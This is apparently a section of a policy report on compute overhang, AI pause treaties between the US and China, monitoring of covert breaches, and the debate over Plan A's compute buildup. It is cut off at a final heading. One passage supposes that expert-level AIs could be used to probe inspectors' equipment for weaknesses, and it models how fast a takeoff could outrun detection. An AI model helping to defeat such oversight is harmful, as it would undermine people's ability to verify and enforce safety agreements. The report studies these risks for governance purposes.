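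The pools model supports the case against pausing algorithm research more than the case against capping compute. If faster spending on training makes the takeoff more abrupt, slower spending should make it less abrupt, because developers would have to use up more of the software pool to reach the level where takeoff starts. A pause that stopped all three kinds of progress equally would leave the pools unchanged, so the takeoff would start later but proceed at the same speed as without the pause.

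That last result depends on the pools never refilling. A commenter objected that the investment pool has been doubling every couple of years, as the world buys more AI chips. Spending quickly now gives the pool less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefit of hurrying. The objection also applies to a cap, because the unused investment pool keeps growing while the cap holds down training budgets. With that correction, the pools model includes the hardware overhang that causes the rebound in Gan's model. In the original versions, the rebound comes entirely from chips in Gan's model and mostly from untried software in the pools model.

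In a model driven by effective compute, capability rises in a single step when a cap ends, unlike in the previous two models. In the takeoff model that Davidson described in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the share of tasks AI can perform depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that AGI requires four factors of ten more effective compute than AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and that human investment alone would add about half a factor of ten per year. If a developer had 16 times as many chips at the end of a two-year limit on run size, its first full-sized run could add 1.2 factors of ten, or more than two years of progress at that rate. The bigger model would then also speed up research. A similar jump occurs in Davidson's simulations of takeoffs shorter than a year, where the effective compute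 gap is small and developers can cross much of it just by putting a larger fraction of the world's chips into one run. The model ignores the delays in reallocating chips, which makes the jump look more sudden than it would be.

### What ten times the compute is worth

All these models need an estimate of how much faster AI progress becomes with more compute. At Gan's elasticity of 0.5, ten times the research compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports a higher estimate from the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.7.

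The gap between the two estimates widens as compute grows. A hundredfold increase in compute makes progress 10 times as fast on the first estimate and 25 times as fast on the second. A ten-thousandfold increase makes it 100 or 625 times as fast. In the earlier example, where a developer's chips grow 16-fold during the two-year limit, progress at the restart is four or nearly seven times as fast.

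Part of the disagreement may be about what the extra chips do. In Greenblatt's equation, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so a company that gets ten times the compute for experiments but keeps the same research staff makes progress 2.8 times as fast. But once AI systems do the research, chips also supply the labour. If the company also runs ten times as many AI researchers, progress becomes ten times as fast, because the exponents for labour and compute add up to one. A fivefold speedup is between these figures, and would be reasonable if extra copies of an AI researcher help, but less than the first ones.

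For this reason, the speed-up from stored compute is probably larger after AI has automated research than before. An elasticity of 0.5 may suit a pause that ends while people still do most of the thinking, but the AI Futures Project's figure seems closer for one that ends late in the takeoff, provided that experiments and training can keep up with so many researchers.

### Whether compute limits automated research

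That condition is the subject of a longer dispute, which began over whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Millions of automated researchers might produce ideas very quickly, but if they have to test each idea in an experiment that uses a lot of compute, they may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the view that compute is what matters to its limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress:

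dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used in experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's growth rate, so halving the growth rate of experiment compute eventually halves that of algorithmic efficiency. In this model, a limit on total chips would leave little unused compute or algorithmic progress to draw on after the limit ended. A limit on run size that didn't restrict experiments would not slow algorithmic progress.

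The paper adopts this assumption as plausible and convenient, and does not test it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make almost the reverse assumption. They hold compute fixed from the moment AI can fully automate AI research, and let the growing ability of the automated researchers drive progress. Automation would not speed up software progress if compute were the only input, but their median guess is that it would at first make progress eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32.

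Other models combine the two inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, divide AI research into many tasks and let AI take over a growing share of them. The compute available for experiments and running AI workers then helps determine how much research gets done. The results depend heavily on how well one input can substitute for another.

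Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. When it is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can get by with few chips. When it is below one, the two are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds back progress. To see how this affects a rebound, suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start of a pause, and compute then grows tenfold. In one case research labour stays the same, and in the other automation has already increased it 16-fold.

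| | Speed-up from ten times the compute, labour unchanged | Speed-up from ten times the compute, labour already 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8× | 6.5× |
| In between (1) | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Substitutes (2) | 4.3× | 2.1× |

If compute and researchers are complements, stored chips are less useful while people do the research, because the company has too few researchers to use them well. Once research is automated, labour is plentiful and compute is scarce, so a sudden supply of chips removes the main obstacle. Anyone who expects a shortage of compute to keep automated research slow should therefore also expect a large rebound if a pause ends with a big stock of unused chips. If clever AIs need few experiments, the stock is less of a concern, but a compute cap would also do less to slow automated research while the cap lasted.

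Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the equation. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in the basic version, but as complements in the version that accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models get larger. The study cannot settle the question, because it covers only four companies and all its data come from before AI did much of the research. But it does identify something both sides could look for, namely whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to run them near full size.

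Evidence from past algorithms gives some support to the claim that progress needs large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a small model about 3.5-fold. Advances that depend on scale can reduce compute needs 10- to 50-fold or more, but only for developers with enough compute to use them. AI researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips might therefore find the smaller gains quickly and then slow down.

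Time is a separate limit that adding chips can't remove. In a comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader pointed out that if a trial takes a week, researchers must wait a week to learn from it, however many other trials they run alongside it. Another reader gave the example of an AI that produces ideas a hundred times as fast as a person. If it can acquire deep new skills only through retraining, the time retraining takes limits how fast it acquires them.

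Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting can greatly reduce the speed-up from extra compute. If a hundredfold increase in compute made all research 25 times as fast, a year's work would take about 15 days. If a tenth of that year consisted of waiting that extra chips could not shorten, the work would take about 50 days, and the overall speed-up would be only about sevenfold. Waiting reduces the largest rebound estimates the most. With ten times the compute and a fivefold speed-up of everything else, the same share of waiting would reduce the overall speed-up only to 3.6-fold, close to the figure from Gan's elasticity.

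## How compute growth shortens the time to answer a secret breach

A pause agreed between two countries can fail even if neither repeals it, because one may secretly resume capability research and the other may notice too late. This danger grows while both comply, because chips keep accumulating while the best model stays the same. A country that starts cheating in the third year begins at the same capability level as one that starts in the first month, but has far more compute to advance with.

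*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how quickly compute growth shortens the time to respond to a secret breach, and how long two rivals would still consider an agreement worthwhile. It uses the same takeoff period and compute growth as Gan's single-developer model and adds a second country, the follower, which starts six months behind.

### How a follower catches up

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it benefits from diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed at the leading frontier:

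follower's speed = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, the follower's research capacity grows at the rate γ (doubling every year), and φ again measures how productive a model of a given capability makes research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap between the leader's capability F and the follower's capability F_B each month. In Gan's example, δ is 10.6 percent and the gap starts at 0.058 on the scale from 0 to 1. Diffusion therefore initially adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

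If the leader halts, diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. The last stretch depends on the follower's own research. If that research has a constant speed a and the initial gap is G₀, then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

A follower that gets four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research takes about twice its original lag to catch up with a halted leader. A follower that starts six months behind can therefore take about 12 months.

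The figures of six and 12 months come from Lifland and colleagues, who judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Measurements fit the estimated lead reasonably well. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched a model only four months older.

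The one-year catch-up time is much less certain. Nobody has measured it, and Gan uses it to infer how much diffusion matters. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, while an eight-month lag implies 58 percent.

Diffusion is real. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which showed developers making increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. But Chinese developers may need their own compute more than Gan's example implies. In that example, a follower that lost all its own research would at first slow down by only a fifth. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad,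 according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Release dates are a rough measure of progress, and Moonshot is one company. Still, learning from another developer's model also takes chips, and if diffusion speeds up as a follower's compute grows, the follower's catch-up time will shrink faster than Gan calculates.

Policies that weaken either source of the follower's progress give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it from 12 months to 13.5.

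### The response window during a pause

Under Gan's agreement, both countries stop capability research and stop adopting methods that would make their models more capable, but safety research continues. The follower stays six months behind as long as both comply.

Suppose the follower then breaks the agreement in secret. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its programme before the follower catches up. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. If the restart is instant, the window is 12 months for a breach at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two years.

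A detection system that was fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors need ten months to find a breach, they will find one that begins on the first day two months before the follower would overtake the leader. If the breach begins a year later, they will find it only after the follower has overtaken the leader. Both countries' best models stay the same during that year, so nothing visible changes.

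Restarting also takes time. After two years of compliance, a leader that had to build a data centre first would have less than two months to discover a breach, even if it matched the record build time of about four months.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses the same four months to set the notice a country should give before openly withdrawing from an agreement. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build. Members need to be able to leave before that country finishes. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements. A fixed notice period also has the same weakness as a fixed detection standard, because neither adjusts for compute that accumulates after the countries sign.

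### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

A country that can respond in time may still find the necessary monitoring too expensive. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. The payoffs also include development costs and the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value.

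| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by advancing alone. Without monitoring, both therefore race.

Monitoring makes a secret advance risky. If the other country discovers it in time, that country restarts and both end up in a race, worth 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so it becomes the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better for the other country than waiting (1.0 against 0.6).

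Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 yields one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months, the critical window, to have a 32 percent chance of discovering a breach. If the follower can catch up in less time, the monitoring that would deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

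| Months of compliance | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to the length of the critical window at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would refuse to pay for adequate monitoring. They could still deter a breach at month 24 if they accepted being worse off than in a race.

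Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, inspectors' chance of discovering a breach in time would be only about 49 percent at the start of the pause and 33 percent at month 18. That may be enough to deter governments that weigh the odds as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against a government that misjudges them or values control more than its rival realizes. Even when monitoring is affordable, a race is still possible, because a country that expects the other to advance does better by advancing too.

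### What moves the date

The shrinking window follows from compute growth, but month 18.9 depends on inputs that Gan chose for illustration.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
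| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. Cooperation does not break down at month 31.8, so that figure understates the benefit. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

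Under matched safety research, the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of the takeoff period, this cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The follower's catch-up time does not change. The extension to month 25.5 still holds unless verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 percent. This calculation applies a result from the simulation to a game with different risks, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

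Compute growth matters more than the length of the takeoff because it determines how fast the window shrinks. If neither country's compute grew during the pause, a breach in the third year would take as long as one on the first day. An effective cap on the total stock of chips, unlike a limit on the size of training runs, could therefore keep the window from shrinking, provided it also held for a country that broke the rest of the agreement. Better methods found during the pause, which Gan's equations leave out, would shrink the window faster because a cheater could use them too.

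The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's main assumptions, a five-year agreement would stop being worthwhile less than a third of the way through, unless monitoring became much cheaper or compute grew more slowly. Gan suggests tightening detection standards over time or ending the pause earlier.

### Rivals that are more alike

On its own, the follower in the main example does research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a country with 1.7 percent of the leader's research compute would reach that speed. Gan also considers followers that do more of their own research and rely less on diffusion. The compute percentages in the table follow from the research speeds in the paper.

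| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after 24 months | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 5.74 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 3.55 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | 1.71 | Never supportable |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | 1.22 | Never supportable |

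All five followers start six months behind, but those with more compute catch up sooner. The time to answer a secret breach also shrinks faster with these followers, because growing compute speeds up their own research but not diffusion. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with that follower possible, but only for about five months under Gan's formula.

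China is probably stronger than the follower in the main example. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, it has received roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If both countries used the same fraction of their chips for research, China would fall between the second and third rows, and an agreement would be supportable for between two and a half and eight months.

However, a secret programme would probably not have all of a country's chips, because inspectors would be watching most of them and a government that moved them all into research would be easier to catch. A programme with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would use about an eighth of China's share. The main example is therefore reasonable for a breach that uses a small part of China's chips, but too optimistic for one that uses most of them.

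If the two countries start with equally capable models, the window as Gan defines it disappears, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed developer makes in the first year of the takeoff, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If the first six months' worth of progress is enough, cooperation is never supportable. A pause that let trailing developers catch up while nobody could advance the frontier would move rivals towards equal capability, where cooperation is harder to support.

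### The assumed inputs

Gan assumes values for the monitoring cost and the national payoffs, besides the inputs carried over from the single-developer model. The values for how much countries care about survival and control are not based on evidence.

One such assumption is that the leader and the follower have equal stakes. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat. The last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60 percent it would fall to 2.9. A stronger leader has more time to respond to a breach, but its rival may also have less to lose by cheating.

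Gan also fixes the leader's window, the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats, at 12 months. That window should shrink too, because the leader's compute also grows. If a leader's breach becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress, the leader is harder to deter than the follower, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 12.4. If the leader has to complete the whole takeoff before its advantage is decisive, the limit remains month 18.9.

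The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The game's 40 percent risk is half the 80 percent in Gan's simulation of two countries racing at full speed. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a joint pause benefits each country much less, and the agreement stops being worthwhile almost immediately. A pause of a year and a half therefore requires governments to fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would refuse to race in response to a breach.

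The most debatable assumption may be that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead while the leader waits out all 36 months. But compute overhang also helps the leader, which restarts with three years of accumulated chips and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6. In this case, the follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for instance militarily, before the leader overtakes it.

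This reassurance depends on the follower having little compute. Under Gan's equations, a follower that put about a seventh as much compute into research as a full-speed leader would finish the takeoff around month 32, before the leader was due to restart. An undiscovered breach would let a follower finish first if it had more than roughly 5 percent of the leader's compute.

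## The dispute over building more compute during a pause

In most proposals for a pause, the growing stock of chips is an unwanted side effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends building more chips while governments hold back software. Critics reply that this would make takeoff far more abrupt if the agreement failed.

### What Plan A proposes

Plan A, released on 9 July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, about a year before AI companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six co-authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

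Under Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this is feasible because only a few companies design or make AI chips, and because a data centre that uses a power plant's worth of electricity is hard to hide. Companies then train stronger models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling, and researchers spend about five years using those models to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

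AI research becomes public, although model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay secret. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of the participating countries decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

Compute is not restrained in this way. According to the plan's supplement on compute, the world's stock grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. It doubles roughly every five months, slightly faster than in Gan's scenario. From 2034 to 2040, growth slows to about 26% to 100% a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude).

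### Why hold back software and not hardware?

Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard the chips in a data centre, while a hidden project can use a new algorithm as soon as it learns of it. In a version of the AI Futures Project's scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project says the secret project advances slowly because it has so little compute, and that this is a main reason to get AI progress from chips instead of algorithms.

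Growth in the legal stock of chips also makes hidden chips matter less. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by one of the co-authors, quotes the team's estimate that a well-run Chinese operation could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a middle estimate of about 0.5 percent, without giving the United States clear evidence. If the legal stock then grew a hundredfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to about 0.005 percent.

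Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people and other models can check for signs of bad intentions. A model might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", strings of numbers it passes to itself that people can't read. A company in a race would have a strong reason to switch. Under an agreement, countries could ban neuralese and make up the lost performance with more chips. Supporters call the extra compute needed a safety tax. If the readable method needed ten times as much compute, compute growth at the plan's early rate would cover the difference in about 17 months.

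The plan's openness partly undermines its case for restraining software, because hidden projects can use published algorithms too. One co-author estimates that hidden projects could use 38 percent of all AI progress if research were fully public. The share would fall to 24 percent if a select group of auditors and researchers saw the research and released only agreed findings, and to 7 percent if that group worked in almost complete isolation. These estimates assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. The co-author accepts the higher share because public research would let many outside experts check whether a model is safe.

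Publication should also slow algorithmic research, since companies gain less from an idea that their rivals can copy immediately. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage. But a reader of its launch post doubted that regulators could hold algorithms back for long. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that made its model subtly smarter. Other companies would copy the method before regulators agreed on whether it mattered, and nobody would want to cause a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. The reader thought regulation would at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

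If that is right, algorithms would still improve a lot. If their efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year, it would still grow about 240-fold in ten years at half the speed. Another reader reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had agreed on a podcast that openness alone would not be enough and that regulation would have to cause most of the slowdown.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, made the main case against the compute build-up in Forethought's newsletter. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the edge of a city and then filling the city with dry tinder structures. These may help people study the fire, but it will spread much faster if it ever gets in.

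Davidson uses the plan's own growth rates, under which compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year from 2030 through 2033 and by 0.2 a year from 2034 through 2039. The world then has about 100 times as much compute at the start of 2033 as at the start of 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate, discussed earlier, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table also shows the result with Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, and with the assumption that a tenth of the original year is waiting that extra chips cannot shorten.

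| If the deal breaks down | At the start of 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, compared with 2030 | 100× | 10,000× |
| Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold compute | 25× | 625× |
| Length of a takeoff that would have lasted a year | 15 days | 14 hours |
| The same, if a tenth of the year is unavoidable waiting | 50 days | 37 days |
| Speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| Length of a takeoff that would have lasted a year | 37 days | 4 days |
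| The same, if a tenth of the year is unavoidable waiting | 69 days | 40 days |

Davidson rounds the 2040 speed-up to 600. This figure is sensitive to the growth rate assumed for the slow later years, which is 0.2 factors of ten a year. At 0.1, the total increase would be 2,500-fold and the fivefold rule would give a speed-up of about 240. At 0.3, the increase would be 40,000-fold and the speed-up about 1,600. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of the fivefold rule, the speed-ups would be 50 and 200.

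By 2040 the stock of compute would be so large that the choice between these two rules would matter less than whether any steps take a fixed amount of time. If a tenth of the work consists of waiting, the takeoff would last between five and six weeks under both rules. If none of it does, the takeoff could last less than a day. Retraining a model and running long experiments take time, so a takeoff lasting weeks seems more likely than one lasting hours. A few weeks would still be very little time to govern a transition that would otherwise have taken a year.

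These figures also assume that the whole takeoff is still to come when the deal fails. Under Plan A, AI would have reached the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, so if the deal failed late, part of the takeoff would already have happened. Less of it would remain, but researchers would have had years to study models close to the dangerous level.

The algorithms that the consortium had banned could contribute to a fast takeoff, as well as more chips. These algorithms would be public, and a country that broke the deal could use them almost at once. If together they cut compute needs tenfold, the effect would be similar to having ten times as many chips. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and know-how for a fast takeoff of their own.

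Davidson concludes that the pause becomes unstable, because one secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to move first. Davidson also concludes that if the deal collapses into an open race, that race is faster and more dangerous than it would have been without Plan A.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would have happened without it. If an ordinary race would almost certainly have ended in disaster, a faster one could hardly be much worse. But if a compute shortage would have prevented an explosive takeoff, Plan A could remove the obstacle that was keeping people safe. This matches the earlier result that stored chips speed up automated research most when researchers can't do without them.

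### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan addresses this by making the build-up reversible. If the deal fails, the countries destroy the compute they have built since signing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, lists reversibility among the plan's four principles in an interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

To make that threat believable, each country puts its new data centres where its rival can easily attack them. The American ones go to Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones to Canada. The chips also stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If China discovers that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres in Mongolia. The United States can do the same to those in Canada. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips in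 "cold storage", matching what it had before the deal, and would use that reserve to start again.

A co-author argues that these locations make violence less likely. A country could not defend a data centre so close to its rival, so if the deal failed, it would wreck the site as it left to keep the rival from seizing it. If the data centres were closer to home, the chips could survive, because the owner might successfully defend them or the rival might decide that an attack was not worthwhile.

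Returning to the 2030 level of compute in 2040 would mean destroying 99.99 percent of the world's supply. Destroying 99 percent would still leave 100 times as much as in 2030, enough to make a takeoff 10 or 25 times as fast. A project that cheated by gaining control of 1 percent of the world's chips in 2040 would also have 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030.

Davidson sees three challenges for this system. First, if a takeoff lasted only days, inspectors who needed days to detect a breach would be too late. Second, a cheater could copy its model weights and new algorithms to another site before losing its data centres, and would then lead the race to rebuild. Third, it might use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment. Davidson proposes training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though the people who strengthen the equipment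 also need to study its weaknesses.

If some research steps cannot be hurried, the estimates above imply that inspectors would have more time than Davidson fears. A system that found a breach within a week would catch a five-week takeoff early enough for a response to make a difference. But the time available to respond shrinks as compute grows, as in Gan's model, so inspectors would have to get faster.

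Even after finding a breach, the rival has to destroy the compute quickly. A country that planned to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping a country's military far from its chips. A third strong power would further complicate enforcement. If Europe caught up, it might place some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe alone, so each would have to trust the other to do its part.

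Davidson worries most about whether a country would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. In this system, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing, with both countries keeping their data centres, and responding in a way that would make both lose nearly everything they had built.

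The response might not even help China win. Under the plan, by 2040 the United States would hold 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Of the compute in the cold-storage reserves, the United States would hold 80 percent, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. Destroying all the compute outside the reserves would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would accept that only if it thought a fast takeoff was more dangerous than losing.

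Plan A puts chip factories and robots, as well as data centres, in zones that the rival can destroy. Otherwise a country with modern chip factories could soon replace its lost data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon replace its lost factories. Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would then mean destroying most of the physical economy. If Nvidia's lobbying could persuade the American government to relax its export controls, the pressure against such destruction would be vastly greater. Davidson suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI systems as the stock of compute grows. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then be catastrophic, and the world would be relying on AI to carry out a plan meant to protect people from AI.

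In Gan's model of a secret breach, the victim only had to threaten to restart its own research. The threat in Plan A requires much more, since the victim must prefer ruin for both sides to a race. The co-author's point about abandoned data centres helps only a little, because the owner has no reason to destroy its chips unless it expects the rival to try to seize them.

Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thought that letting any of a few countries halt AI for everyone would, if it worked, be a big improvement on letting them shut out chosen opponents while exempting themselves. Another critic, Kyle Corbitt, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada on the grounds that the country was an easy target. Zvi thought voters might agree if the money was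 good enough.

Another problem, raised by a reader of the launch post, is that the threat of destruction mainly deters open defiance. Governments have more often cheated quietly, in ways too small or too deniable to justify a drastic response. A president seems unlikely to order the destruction of most of the economy over a suspicious pattern in an inspection log.

### Limiting hardware and advancing through software

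Davidson proposes instead that countries ban new data centres and chip factories but let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The stock of chips would stop growing, so a breakdown of the agreement would release much less pent-up progress. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would restrict both chips and research.

Davidson considers the loss of the safety tax a serious drawback. With fewer chips, the best models that reason in readable text would be less capable, so researchers might have to turn sooner to models that reason in neuralese, which people can't read. But Davidson expects that researchers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese models safe anyway. Under Plan A, they would have stronger, easily checked models to help them, while under the alternative they would have weaker models but less reason to fear that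 the deal would collapse before they finished.

The other drawback is that software tends to leak. If a hidden project had 0.5 percent of the world's compute and a copy of every frontier algorithm, everyone else combined would have about 200 times as much compute. If the legal stock had grown 100-fold while the hidden project's stayed the same, they would have about 20,000 times as much. A hardware limit therefore makes a hidden project more dangerous, although it makes an open breakdown of the pause less so. To address this, Davidson would improve security and favor algorithms that work well only at a very large scale. Companies could also design their software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other chips.

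Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall but leans toward starting with software because it keeps more options open. If countries limited hardware and later found they could not make neuralese safe, they could still build more chips. If they started by building chips and later found they could not detect cheating quickly, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories to change course, which few governments would do willingly.

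The argument is persuasive because countries would learn much of what is now uncertain, such as how well inspection works, during the deal. Switching to hardware would be slow, though, because large data centres and chip factories take years to build, and countries that stopped building would also lose skilled workers and suppliers. The option to switch would be of little use in a crisis, although it would be valuable in a stable agreement.

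*Additional research for Plan A*, by the plan's own team, acknowledges that limiting compute instead of algorithms could answer Davidson's objection and might be easier to enforce. A reader commenting on the launch post proposed a similar plan in which heavy restrictions on chip supply would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project considered this one of about five plans that could compete with its own.

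Another reader wanted to go further and destroy many existing chips, along with chip factories and their equipment. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would give countries time to negotiate again if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worried about hidden chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would matter little under Plan A, could give a country a real advantage once nearly everyone else had lost theirs.

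### How likely the deal is to fail

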